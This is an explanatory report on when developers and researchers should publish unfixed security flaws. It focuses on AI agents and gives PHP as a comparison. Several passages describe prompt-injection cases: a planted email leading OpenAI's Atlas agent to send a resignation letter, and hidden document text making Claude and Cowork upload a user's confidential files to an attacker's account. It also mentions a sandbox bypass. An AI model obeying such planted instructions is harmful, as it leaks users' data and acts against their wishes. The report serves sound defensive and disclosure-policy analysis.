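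In OpenAI's demonstration, a malicious email told the agent to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the resignation letter. OpenAI used this attack to strengthen Atlas's defences, and it had already given all Atlas users a version of the agent trained against its automated attacker. OpenAI had therefore already worked on the one specific attack it published, but the wider class of such attacks remained unfixed.

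OpenAI gave no success rates, so readers could not tell how much the update had helped. It advised users to stay logged out of accounts the task doesn't need, check what the agent asks them to confirm, and give it narrow instructions. The admission is useful to someone deciding whether to let an agent read her email, but less so once she has decided to, because it doesn't identify which tasks are currently most dangerous.

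In July 2026 The Decoder was still citing the December statement as OpenAI's position. GPT-5.6 Sol did only slightly better than GPT-5.5 in the Gray Swan results, at 20.0 per cent against 20.8, which doesn't suggest that OpenAI's models had improved much by then. Those figures are for the models, not Atlas, which has other protections around its model. OpenAI's disclosure page does not list the flaws the company already knows about.

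### Public issues and private advisories

Open-source projects usually have a public issue tracker, where anyone can report bugs and read other people's reports. Most of the larger projects ask people who find security flaws not to report them there. GitHub lets finders report a vulnerability privately, and maintainers can draft an advisory that only they and people they invite can see, then publish it when the fix is ready.

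This separation depends on the person reporting a problem recognising it as a security flaw, which is harder with agents. A user whose agent ran a command he didn't ask for may think he has found an ordinary bug and describe an unfixed vulnerability in public. The unverified complaint on Google's forum about Antigravity displaying secrets may have been an example. A maintainer who notices such an issue can move the discussion to a private advisory, but other people may already have read it.

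Private reporting can also end without any public notice. Claude Code has a network sandbox that blocks connections to sites the user has not approved, and Anthropic has published its source code so that outsiders can check it. SecurityWeek reported Guan's claim that Anthropic had silently patched a flaw that let an attacker bypass the sandbox. A different researcher had found an earlier flaw, in which a setting meant to block all traffic allowed all of it instead. That flaw received a CVE, and Anthropic fixed it on 26 November 2025.

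A silent fix is especially awkward in open-source software, because anyone may be able to identify the flaw by comparing the old and new code.

### The flaw in Claude Cowork

In October 2025 Rehberger found that a hidden instruction could make Claude send a user's private data to an attacker's Anthropic account. Claude ran code in an environment that blocked most of the internet, but it could still reach Anthropic's service, and nothing checked whose account received the data. He reported the flaw on 25 October, according to Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*. Anthropic closed the report within an hour, calling the flaw a model safety issue and therefore out of scope. By 30 October Anthropic had told him that such flaws were in scope and that it should not have closed the report.

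Anthropic had already warned in its documentation that someone could trick Claude into sending data to malicious third parties, and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. But the default network setting allowed access only to a short list of approved sites, and Rehberger pointed out that users might wrongly assume this was secure. Users who assume that can easily discount a general warning.

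On 12 January 2026 Anthropic released Cowork, which does office work on files in a folder the user chooses. Willison (2026), in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, quotes Anthropic's warnings to users. In its announcement, Anthropic described prompt injection and said that agent safety was still under development across the industry. On its help page, it advised people to keep sensitive files, such as financial documents, away from Cowork and to look out for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". Willison thought Anthropic was honest about the risk, but that it was unfair to expect non-programmers to recognise such actions.

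Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that the flaw Rehberger had reported also affected Cowork. Hidden text in a document made the agent upload a confidential loan estimate to an attacker's account without asking the user for approval. The main demonstration used Haiku, a smaller Claude model, but a separate test also succeeded against Opus 4.5. PromptArmor said Anthropic had acknowledged the flaw but not fixed it. It said it published because Anthropic had left users to avoid the risk themselves, and they needed to see what an attack looked like.

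Anthropic at first emphasised that users were responsible for monitoring the agent. By 16 January it had confirmed plans to change Cowork's virtual machine (the isolated environment where the agent runs code) and how the machine interacted with the vulnerable service, according to *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026).

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, which Willison (2026) described on 30 May as just published, describes the fix. A program inside the virtual machine now rejects requests to Anthropic's service unless they carry that machine's own credentials. Rehberger had suggested much the same remedy in October, which was to let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Anthropic gives no date for the change. If the flaw was still open on 16 January, the fix came between about 12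 and 31 weeks after his report.

Anthropic lists the flaw under the heading "Risk we missed" and attributes its discovery to a third-party disclosure. "Missed" is generous, because a researcher had reported the flaw before Cowork existed as a product. However, the team that built Cowork may not have heard about his report, especially since Anthropic had at first closed it. The later account is still much more informative than the launch warnings. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) explains the account's main lesson, that approving a web address gives an agent access to every function available there.

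A specific notice in October could have told people using Claude to run code that the default network setting did not protect them and that they could turn network access off. Cowork's users had fewer options because the product needs Anthropic's service to work. They could still have kept confidential files out of the folder, as the help page advised, and a notice about a known flaw would have given them a much stronger reason to do so.

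### How the forms compare

The table compares one example of each form with Google's list. The entries for public trackers describe general practice, since projects differ.

| Form and example | Names a specific flaw | Promises a fix | Gives a date | Tells users what to do | Makes new reports ineligible for reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch warning: Cowork | No | No | No | Yes, in general terms | No |
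| Documentation: Cowork's safety page | Names a gap in one safeguard | No | No | Implies a change of setting | No |
| Success rate: Claude in Chrome | No | Says work is under way | No | Very little | No |
| Unsolved class: OpenAI on Atlas | No | Promises continued work only | No | Yes | No |
| Public issue tracker | Usually | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Usually, if there is a bounty |
| List of known issues: Antigravity | Names two weaknesses | Says work is under way | No | For one of the two | Yes |

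The general forms are easier to publish because they reveal little that attackers can use and rarely go out of date. But they do little to reduce duplicate reports, because a researcher who reads that 0.3 per cent of attacks still work on Fable 5 can't tell which attacks those are.

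## Does publishing an unfixed issue protect users or help attackers?

Publishing an unfixed issue helps users when they can act on the notice and attackers learn little from it, but it harms users who can only wait for the fix if it points attackers to a flaw they would have missed. Nearly all the evidence comes from ordinary software. AI tools have recently made a small hint about a flaw in such software much more useful to an attacker. With AI agents, attackers already know that prompt injection works, so a general notice about it tells them very little.

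### The case for posting

The case for publishing an unfixed flaw is that attackers probably know about it or will soon find it, users can reduce their exposure once they know, and publicity speeds up the fix. If attackers already know or soon will, publishing adds almost no risk for users, and even a small benefit justifies it. Otherwise, users' precautions and the faster fix have to prevent more harm than the extra attacks cause.

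Attackers sometimes find flaws first. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 zero-days in 2025, meaning flaws that someone exploited before the developer had released a fix. Criminals have also begun to use AI to search for flaws. Google found that several groups had used it to discover a way around two-factor authentication in a popular open-source system, though their attack failed, according to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026).

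Different defenders often find the same flaws, which suggests that attackers could find them too. In August 2026 three teams found closely related attacks on PHP that could let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in. PHP is the programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites. The security company Calif told PHP's developers on 11 August, OpenAI independently found the same cause, and another company, Wiz, reported its findings on 24 August (Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos* gives the dates).

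This is weaker evidence than it looks. Calif was working in an OpenAI programme, with OpenAI's tools, on code that the PHP Foundation had asked it to check, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). An attacker with no particular reason to look there might have taken much longer. PHP's maintainers had known about the underlying defect since 2024, and there is no public record of an attack during the next two years. Wiz researcher Sagi Tzadik told WIRED that the defect had stayed unfixed because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one", according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. A developer's judgement that nobody will exploit a flaw can therefore become outdated even if the flaw hasn't changed.

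The first premise is much stronger for agents, because anyone can install one, put hidden text on a web page and see what happens, without reading any source code. Outsiders found several flaws in Antigravity within a week of its launch.

The second premise depends on whether a useful precaution exists. On 23 October 2026, PHP's developers published a related flaw they had not yet fixed. According to ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update*, they recommended turning off one feature until the next regular release and explained which applications could safely leave it on. This notice is close to ideal because an administrator can follow it in a few minutes and lose very little. Google's list for Antigravity offered a comparable step for only one of its two entries.

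Older economic research supports Schneier's argument that publication makes companies repair flaws. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If a secret flaw had a 1 per cent chance of being patched each day, the average wait would be 100 days. Disclosure would raise that chance to about 2.5 per cent and cut the average wait to about 40 days.

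That study used data from the early 2000s, before most large companies had settled procedures for private reports. Who publishes also matters. Google became more responsive after Mindgard went public about Antigravity, and Anthropic did after PromptArmor went public about Cowork, but in both cases an outsider chose the timing and wording. A company that posts its own list of unfixed issues chooses both itself, and may feel much less pressure.

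A private demonstration can also be enough to get a flaw fixed. PHP's developers had known about the defect for two years, and work on it "stalled and restarted repeatedly over months", according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* (2026). They released a fix about ten weeks after Calif privately showed them that an attacker could use it.

### The case against posting

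Opponents of publishing an unfixed issue argue that the notice gives attackers useful information, that most users will not act on it, and that a fix will usually arrive soon enough that waiting does little harm.

Critics of publishing unfixed issues are often right that users won't act on the warning. When PHP released a security fix, nearly 73 per cent of PHP installations were running versions that were no longer officially supported. People who have ignored free updates for years are unlikely to take a temporary precaution.

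Those who do act may face major disruption. In the UK, 32 government services went offline while staff applied the PHP updates, largely as a precaution, and the Japanese bank Mitsubishi UFJ suspended some of its internet services. Precautions for an agent are less disruptive, but they can remove much of the reason for using it. A programmer who has to approve every command by hand can't leave several agents working in the background.

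How soon a fix arrives varies widely. PHP's fix was two days away when news of the flaws leaked, while Cowork's took at least 12 weeks. Developers with many reports to handle will probably take even longer. The file-copying program rclone received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and over 40 in one month of 2026. About three-quarters of the recent reports contained something that needed attention.

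In *TLP Is Not a Suggestion*, the security company Akamai defends keeping flaws secret until the agreed date. It argues that when someone inside an embargo publishes early to get attention, "every customer outside the circle pays for it in hours of exposure". This is a fair criticism of companies that race each other to break news. But Akamai has an interest in the arrangement, because it sells protection and benefits from early access to information about flaws. Customers outside the circle are also exposed during the embargo if an attacker already knows about the flaw.

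### How much a hint gives away

In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, reported that his website began receiving requests that tested for a flaw within about ten minutes of a security fix becoming public for discussion. In his account, quoted in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026), he inferred that automated programs were watching public code. Some of the requests could have been coincidental, since automated scanners test websites for common flaws all the time.

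A published fix greatly helps attackers, because it shows which lines of code were wrong. This problem is older than AI agents. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, found that flaws with a published patch attracted more attacks on average than either secret flaws or published flaws with no patch. When a vendor patched a previously unpublished flaw, attacks rose sharply. If that still holds, some attacks that people blame on early notices would have followed the fix anyway.

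Madhavapeddy's other finding is more worrying for developers who want to post a notice without a fix. He gave his AI agents only a rough idea of the flaw, and they found it. He could therefore have exploited it "well before the public patch was available", according to a passage quoted in Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026). But this was a single flaw in a project he knew well, and he could recognise the right answer when he saw it. An attacker would have to spend time on false leads.

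A hint helps an attacker by narrowing the search. In a hypothetical case, one search by an AI agent costs $500 and has a 1 per cent chance of finding a usable flaw, so the attacker spends an average of $50,000 per flaw. If a notice names the component and raises the chance to 50 per cent, the average falls to $1,000. Withholding the technical details may therefore protect users less than it used to.

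The PHP leak of October 2026 tested this on a much larger scale. The developers and their partners had agreed to keep the two flaws secret until 22 October. A consultant then posted the CVE numbers on a discussion site, hoping to warn people who update PHP on a regular cycle. The consultant, who had not known about the embargo according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, later apologised. The post gave about as much detail as a cautious developer might put in a notice. It said that the flaws allowed an attacker to run code and which versions they affected, but not how they worked.

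The times below come from the PHP Foundation's timeline, reported in Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026), and Amazon's records of attacks on its decoy servers, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Amazon's decoys record one attempt to exploit the flaws |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The CVE numbers spread online |
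| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its attack by mistake |
| 21 October, about 02:00 | Amazon's decoys record the first of several new attempts |
| 21 October, 07:41 | The software company Chainguard releases the fix early |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the fix, a day ahead of plan |

New attempts began about eleven hours after the CVE numbers spread. Chainguard's early release can't explain the first of them, because it came more than five hours after that attempt. But Calif's video came out during those eleven hours, so the case doesn't show that the CVE numbers alone were enough. Because there was also an attempt on 17 October, someone outside the group probably knew about the flaws before the leak. Amazon could not tell how they knew, or whether any of the early attempts would have worked on a real server.

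Counts from Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, are more dramatic. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, reported "thousands" of exploit attempts in the ten hours before PHP's official announcement, "tens of thousands" in the next 45 minutes, and millions by late that day, according to The Straits Times' *Cloudflare sees millions of exploit attempts after PHP disclosure*. Taken literally, these counts mean the hourly rate rose by a factor of between about 13 and 1,300 after the announcement.

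The relevant evidence against early notices is the thousands of attempts made before PHP released the fix. Most of the later rise doesn't count against them, because it came with the fix, which PHP would have released the next day anyway. As a rough comparison, Cloudflare (2025) added protection against an earlier flaw, in the web software React, the day before the flaw became public in December 2025. That flaw didn't leak, and Cloudflare saw no attempts until publication. The leak probably caused most of the attempts before the PHP fix, but two cases in different software can't show how many.

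Attempts are also a poor measure of harm. The security company Sophos reported a successful PHP breach, then withdrew the report after finding only scanning and failed attempts. A researcher told TechRadar that much of the attack code in circulation did not work reliably on real systems (*AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix*, 2026). The following week CISA listed both flaws as exploited, and decoy servers had recorded attackers running code, but there were still no known breaches, according to Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*. Breaches often come to light weeks or months later.

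### A simple model

The two cases disagree about a few quantities, and a simple model shows how these trade off. Let *r*₀ be the rate of harm per exposed user if the developer says nothing, and *r*₁ the rate if it posts a notice. Let *T*₀ and *T*₁ be the remediation windows in each case. Finally, let *u* be the share of exposure that users remove after reading the notice. Posting lowers expected harm when

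(1 − *u*) *r*₁*T*₁ < *r*₀*T*₀.

The left side is the harm with a notice, and the right side is the harm without one. The table gives the value *u* must exceed for posting to help, assuming harm rises in proportion to attacks. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any real product.

| Attacks after posting | Same window | Window halved | Window doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as many | 20% | No reduction needed | 60% |
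| Twice as many | 50% | 0% | 75% |
| Five times as many | 80% | 60% | 90% |
| Twenty times as many | 95% | 90% | 97.5% |

A 25 per cent rise in attacks is easy to offset, but a fivefold rise is much harder. Users would have to remove more than four-fifths of their exposure if the fix takes as long as it would have without publication, or more than three-fifths if it takes half as long.

Few notices would achieve even the smaller reductions. Suppose 10 per cent of users read a notice, half of those act on it, and the precaution removes 80 per cent of their exposure. Then *u* is 4 per cent and, with an unchanged window, posting helps only if attacks rise by less than about 4 per cent. A page for bug hunters could easily reduce exposure by less. A warning inside the product could reduce it by much more, as could a notice read by a company's security staff, who can change a setting for thousands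 of people at once.

Publishing an unfixed flaw can help even users who do nothing in response, if it leads to a faster fix. If publicity shortened the wait as much as Arora, Krishnan and colleagues' result implies, from 100 days to 40, the rate of attacks could rise to two and a half times its earlier level before users were worse off. This assumes that a fix is possible and that the developer wasn't already working as fast as it could, and neither assumption is safe for prompt injection.

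The same calculation applies to the PHP leak. When the CVE numbers spread, the planned release was 47 hours away, and the developers cut the wait to 23 hours. Assuming administrators halved their exposure during those 23 hours by taking sites offline or blocking attacks, the leak reduced the expected harm to users only if the rate of harm rose less than about fourfold. Amazon had reported a single attempt before the leak, and Cloudflare saw thousands afterwards. On these assumptions, the leak very probably raised the expected harm, even though the recorded harm is close to zero.

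The model leaves out the burden of taking precautions, which was large for PHP, and the benefit of telling people to look for earlier theft. It also treats all exposure alike, although users who follow security notices are probably more careful than average to begin with. And it covers only one product, while attackers may reuse an idea from a notice against another company's agent.

### Why Google's 0.23 per cent cannot settle it

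Only 0.23 per cent of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 had been seen in real attacks by August, according to figures from Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks attackers, reported in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). At first sight, this suggests that publishing a flaw is nearly harmless.

GTIG's percentage shows that attackers ignore most flaws, so a developer should not assume that every notice will start a wave of attacks. But the model needs the ratio of harm with a notice to harm without one, which a single percentage doesn't provide. Most of the flaws in GTIG's count probably became public along with a fix. An unfixed flaw may be more attractive to attackers because every user still has it.

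Individual flaws also differ widely from the average, and one exploited flaw in a popular product can do more damage than hundreds that attackers ignore. After researchers using an AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software, one group of attackers exploited it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups did so within a week. Mechler and Lister reported in *Cloud Threat Horizons* that the usual gap between disclosure and exploitation fell from weeks to days in the second half of 2025.

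Counts of exploited flaws also vary widely by source. GTIG recorded 141 in the first eight months of 2026, while the security company VulnCheck identified nearly 500 in the first six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026). VulnCheck's count may be higher partly because it includes older flaws that attackers had only recently started using.

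GTIG's data partly support both sides. The group counted about 11 zero-days a month in 2026, or roughly 88 over the eight months. If these are among the 141, attackers exploited more than half of the flaws before a fix existed. But GTIG attributes most of the growth in exploitation to flaws that were already public, and suspects that AI is helping attackers turn patches and announcements into working attacks.

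The percentage is even less informative about agents. GTIG tracked 2,076 vulnerabilities in AI-related software from January 2025 to August 2026 and found only a few that attackers had definitely exploited. But its examples are mostly conventional flaws in programs built around models. Cloud companies often fix flaws without requesting a CVE, so the count misses many weaknesses in hosted agents.

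Successful attacks on agents may also be hard to detect. When hidden text makes an agent send a file somewhere, the agent uses the same tools and permissions as it does for legitimate work. The user's computer may record nothing unusual, and the user may not notice. A low count of known attacks could mean that such attacks are rare or that few people can detect them.

### Detail, workarounds and kinds of flaw

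A developer can disclose an unfixed issue at different levels of detail. It can name the danger, identify the feature responsible, or publish a working demonstration. Each level gives attackers more information, but users usually need only the first two. Someone deciding whether to open a stranger's project in Antigravity needs to know that the agent may leak files and which setting reduces the risk, but not the hidden text that causes the leak.

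Demonstrations still seem to help attackers. After Calif mistakenly published its video, repeated attempts rose sharply, according to TIME's account in UA.News' *AI found a longstanding PHP vulnerability; patch released early*. But Madhavapeddy's experience suggests that naming the feature may now reveal nearly as much as a demonstration, at least when attackers can read the code. A developer should assume that withholding the demonstration will delay a capable attacker by hours or days, and decide whether that is long enough for users to act.

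Publishing a workaround can itself help attackers, because an instruction to turn off one rarely used feature reveals where the flaw is. The PHP project took that risk in its notice of 23 October. The flaw needed an unusual combination of code and settings, so few sites were vulnerable, and their owners had a simple remedy. If the same flaw had affected every site and the only precaution had been to go offline, it would have been better to wait a few days for the fix before publishing.

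A general warning about agents rarely helps attackers. Advice to turn off automatic commands, or to keep confidential files out of an agent's folder, gives them no information they couldn't guess.

This is partly because prompt injection is a well-known class of weakness, whereas PHP's flaws were particular defects. Secrecy about a particular defect can end once an engineer corrects the code. Antigravity's users would probably not have been safer if they had learned earlier about the flawed search tool that Pillar reported.

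For the general class, waiting for a complete fix could mean never telling users. Users can limit the damage even without a fix. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025) recommends running agents in isolated environments and splitting up tasks so that no single step combines everything an attacker needs. Users can take these precautions for as long as the weakness exists, so a notice is much more useful than it would be for a flaw due to be fixed next week.

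Many flaws in agents combine a general weakness with a particular defect. The weakness may be the model's tendency to follow hidden text, and the defect a default setting that allows data to leak. A developer can warn about the weakness immediately and withhold details of the defect until it has changed the setting. In the case of PromptArmor's attack on Antigravity, for example, Google could have corrected the browser's list of approved sites without telling anyone beforehand.

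### When a list lowers the pressure to fix

In the model, posting either shortens the remediation window or leaves it unchanged, but a list of known issues could also lengthen it. Researchers who can't earn a reward for a listed flaw have less reason to study it, so the developer gets fewer reminders that it is still there. In the table, even when attacks rise by only a quarter, doubling the window raises the reduction that users must achieve from 20 to 60 per cent.

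A list also weakens the finder's threat to publish, which coordinated disclosure relies on to get issues fixed, because the company has already published a general description. The company can reply that the issue is known, as Google did to Mindgard, and journalists may lose interest in a problem the developer has admitted. Some finders now set shorter publication deadlines, but these put little pressure on a company that has already accepted the embarrassment.

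Researchers may respond by skipping the private report, as PromptArmor did with Antigravity. Google saved some triage time but gave up information that would have helped it.

A public list of unfixed issues can itself put pressure on a company to fix them if it shows how long each one has been there. An issue that has been publicly listed for nine months is more embarrassing than one in a private record, and a business customer can ask about it before renewing a contract.

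The incentive of payment is easier to restore than the incentive of embarrassment. A developer could keep paying for reports that show a new route to a listed harm or an attack that defeats the recommended workaround. Google's request for attacks that worked with automatic commands off was a step in this direction. A developer could also let the exclusion expire, making a listed flaw eligible for payment again if it is still open after, say, three months. That would cost the company money only if it was slow to fix the flaw, and it would give outsiders a reason to check whether the flaw had been fixed.

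## How long should a finder wait before publishing?

For most of the past decade the usual answer has been 90 days, but deadlines are getting shorter. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, will cut its deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. From 1 January 2027, Anthropic will give developers 30 days to fix the serious flaws it reports to them. Both argue that AI has made it much more likely that someone else will find the same flaw during a long wait. Anthropic does not offer a similar deadline to outsiders who find flaws in its own products.

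### Where the 90-day custom came from

For over a decade, Google's researchers let the developer of a faulty product decide when they could publish the flaws they found, according to Project Zero (2019). Many fixes took more than six months, and some flaws were never fixed. Project Zero therefore gave developers 90 days, after which it would publish the details even if there was no fix.

A deadline saves the finder from negotiating over every report. The developer gets a predictable period of secrecy, and its engineers get a good reason to put the repair ahead of other work. The deadline also limits how long other people can know about a flaw without telling users, although it can't guarantee a fix.

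Developers have usually met the deadline or come close. Between February 2015 and July 2025, they fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws (85 per cent) within 90 days and another 238 within a 14-day grace period. Project Zero published the other 60 while they were still unfixed. Google (2015) reported that developers had fixed 95 per cent of 73 recent flaws within 90 days, but it counted only flaws both reported and fixed in the previous five months, so it left out the slowest repairs.

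It is harder to show that the deadline caused the faster fixes. Project Zero mentions one developer that responded 40 per cent faster over seven years and another that doubled the frequency of its security updates, but it chose those examples itself. The contrast with the previous decade is more persuasive, though developers may also have improved for other reasons.

Project Zero has also argued that publishing an unfixed flaw adds little danger, because its reports usually cover only one of several flaws an attacker needs, and anyone skilled enough to do the rest could probably find other flaws without the report. That argument was stronger when completing an attack took an expert a lot of work. Now that AI can do some of that work, a missed deadline is probably more dangerous for users than it was in 2019.

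### Project Zero's move to 30 days

Until November 2026, if a developer fixed a flaw in time, Project Zero waited another 30 days before publishing the details so that users could install the fix. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced the end of this arrangement on 13 November. Project Zero will now publish a set number of days after reporting a flaw, whether or not the developer has fixed it.

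The table shows the day details would appear. Days 47 and 83 are the examples in Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, which explained the old rule.

| Fix released | Old rule | 90 days (now) | 60 days (from 2 February 2027) | 30 days (from 3 January 2028) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | Day 50 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 47 | Day 77 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30, before the fix |
| Day 83 | Day 113 | Day 90 | Day 60, before the fix | Day 30, before the fix |
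| Day 100, in the grace period | Day 120 | Day 90, before the fix | Day 60, before the fix | Day 30, before the fix |

At first, the change gives the customers of a fast developer more time. If a fix comes out on day 20, they have 70 days to install it before Project Zero publishes the details, compared with 30 under the old rule. Customers of slower developers lose time immediately, partly because Project Zero has also abolished the grace period. Without that period, the 238 flaws that developers fixed a few days late would have become public before their fixes, unless the developers had fixed them sooner.

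One of Silvanovich's reasons is that attackers who use language models are more likely to rediscover a flaw while it is still secret. She also says they can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so withholding the details for another month creates "a false sense of secrecy". Her team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and it no longer has time to negotiate with developers over each one.

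Much of that negotiation was about whether a developer had fixed a flaw. Project Zero will still tell readers whether it thinks there is a fix, but its view will not affect the publication date. This policy would suit flaws in AI agents, because a fix for prompt injection may only make an attack succeed less often, and the finder and developer could argue for weeks about whether that was enough.

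Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) describes a few exceptions to the 90-day deadline. A separate Google policy sets a seven-day deadline for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Project Zero may publish early if someone else has already released the details or the developer asks. Hardware flaws may occasionally get longer. Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors, stayed private for 216 days, but by 2025 Project Zero had granted only ten extensions in 2,103 cases.

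Project Zero also publishes a list of unfixed flaws. Under a trial that Willis (2025) announced, it publishes the developer, the product, the date of the report and the deadline within about a week of reporting each flaw. For example, its *Reporting Transparency* page listed flaws in Apple's software reported on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

Project Zero's list gives a date but doesn't describe the weakness, so users can do little except prepare for an update, whereas Google's list for Antigravity described the weaknesses without giving a date. Project Zero considers a product's name useless to attackers, but that may be less true now that AI agents can find a flaw from a rough hint. Some of its entries are more specific and name a component, such as Apple's image frameworks.

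### A worked example under Anthropic's rules

Anthropic uses its Claude models to look for flaws in other people's software. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), it cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for the rest. It also cut the wait between a patch and the publication of full technical details from 45 days to 30. If nobody answers its first report, it now aims to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days rather than 30. The rest of its March 2026 policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, still applies, so Anthropic aims to tell the public about a flaw when the patch comes out or the deadline arrives, whichever is earlier.

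Suppose Anthropic reports a serious flaw on 10 January 2027 and the developer releases a patch on day 20 (30 January). Anthropic would aim to publish a notice that same day and the full technical details on 1 March. The table also shows cases that go less well.

| Case | First notice | Full technical details |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flaw, patch on day 20 | 30 January | 1 March |
| Serious flaw, no patch | 9 February | No set date |
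| Serious flaw, no patch, 14-day extension | 23 February | No set date |
| Less serious flaw, no patch | 24 February | No set date |
| Attackers already exploiting the flaw, no patch | 17 January | No set date |

The last column is mostly empty because Anthropic counts the wait for full details from the release of a patch. VulnCheck, a security company, criticised the March policy for giving two different publication points. The example shows how the two can be consistent, but Anthropic has not clearly defined how much the first notice should reveal.

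If Project Zero reported the same flaw on the same day, it would publish everything on 10 April, assuming its February change applied only to later reports. The two organisations also disagree about what to do after a patch. If Silvanovich is right that attackers can quickly work out the flaw once a patch is out, Anthropic's extra 30 days mostly keep information from defenders. The delay may still hinder less capable attackers, who benefit more from a ready-made demonstration.

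Anthropic makes exceptions for software that is slow to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a shared technical standard. In those cases it will agree on a timetable with the developer. A developer that is making progress can ask for a 14-day extension.

Anthropic has not always kept to its existing deadline. It says that some serious flaws it reported over 90 days ago are still secret, and it is giving their maintainers another 30 days before it publishes them. On its dashboard for 2 November 2026, Anthropic counted 5,087 flaws reported to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for only 629, or 12 per cent. Many of the others may have been reported recently. Nearly two-thirds of the reports went to maintainers without an independent check, so some are probably false alarms. The new deadlines will not cover findings that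 no person has reviewed. Even so, Anthropic could soon publish many unfixed flaws.

The dashboard also lets Anthropic prove what it knew and when. Before it tells a maintainer about a flaw, Anthropic publishes a fingerprint, a string of characters computed from the details. Nobody can recover the details from the fingerprint, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can check that they match. A developer could use the same method for its private record of known issues, to show a disappointed finder that it already knew about a flaw without revealing the flaw to attackers beforehand.

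### OpenAI's plan has stages but no dates

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) does not commit the company to a strict timetable. Under it, OpenAI usually publishes a flaw in someone else's software only with the developer's consent. It may publish without consent if attackers are exploiting the flaw, if the developer can't be reached or isn't acting diligently, or if publication is essential to protect people.

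OpenAI's approach is close to the one Google's researchers abandoned, although OpenAI has kept the option of publishing against the developer's wishes. A developer can't tell when OpenAI would use that option, so it probably has less effect than a fixed deadline. Flexible timing is more useful when a flaw is unusually difficult to fix and the developer is working on it in good faith.

In October 2026 OpenAI proposed a more detailed process for critical flaws in widely used software, based on its work on PHP. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response*, describes the stages:

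1. The maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix. They also have AI models look for ways around the fix and for related flaws.
2. Organisations that need time to prepare get early notice. A hosting company might use it to test a temporary protection.
3. The group brings in governments.
4. Once the plans for the fix and publication are firm, the maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
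5. After the patch comes out, the group publishes guidance and helps operators install it.

The maintainers decide who gets early notice, taking into account each organisation's role in protecting others, how much time it needs and whether it can keep the flaw secret. Everyone would reconsider the timetable if the flaw leaked, if attackers began using it, if a public patch revealed it or if the repair stalled. OpenAI has not proposed a number of days and is asking others how long the wait should be.

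Telling more people about a flaw before publication makes a leak more likely, as the PHP case showed. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with third parties because it has seen such arrangements cause leaks and slow down patches. For PHP, the risk may still have been worthwhile, since hosting companies could protect many websites at once. Fewer people usually need to know in advance about a flaw in a single coding agent.

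### Flaws that outsiders find in AI products

The deadlines above apply when an AI developer finds a flaw in someone else's software. Developers have separate rules for outsiders who find flaws in AI products, and these can be much stricter about publication.

| Developer | What it asks of outsiders | What it does with flaws it finds elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Reasonable notice before they publish | Project Zero publishes after 90 days, falling to 60 and then 30 |
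| Anthropic | Silence until it gives written confirmation, with no deadline of its own | Publishes after 30 or 45 days for reports from January 2027 |
| OpenAI | Silence while it works on a fix | Usually waits for consent, with no strict timetable |

Google asks for notice rather than permission, so a finder can set her own deadline. Project Zero sends its reports on Chrome and Android through the same process as other outsiders. But Google may find its new standard difficult to meet. It took about eight weeks to fix the flaw that Pillar Security reported in Antigravity's secure mode. Under a 30-day deadline, the details would have been public more than three weeks before the fix.

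OpenAI fairly consistently prefers that finders wait for the developer, both when it receives reports and when it makes them. It has allowed publication at least once after a fix. *URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026), a report on Bugcrowd, describes private data leaking between ChatGPT users. Bugcrowd lists the flaw as fixed and the reward as $2,000. This one case doesn't show how OpenAI would treat a finder who wanted to publish before a fix.

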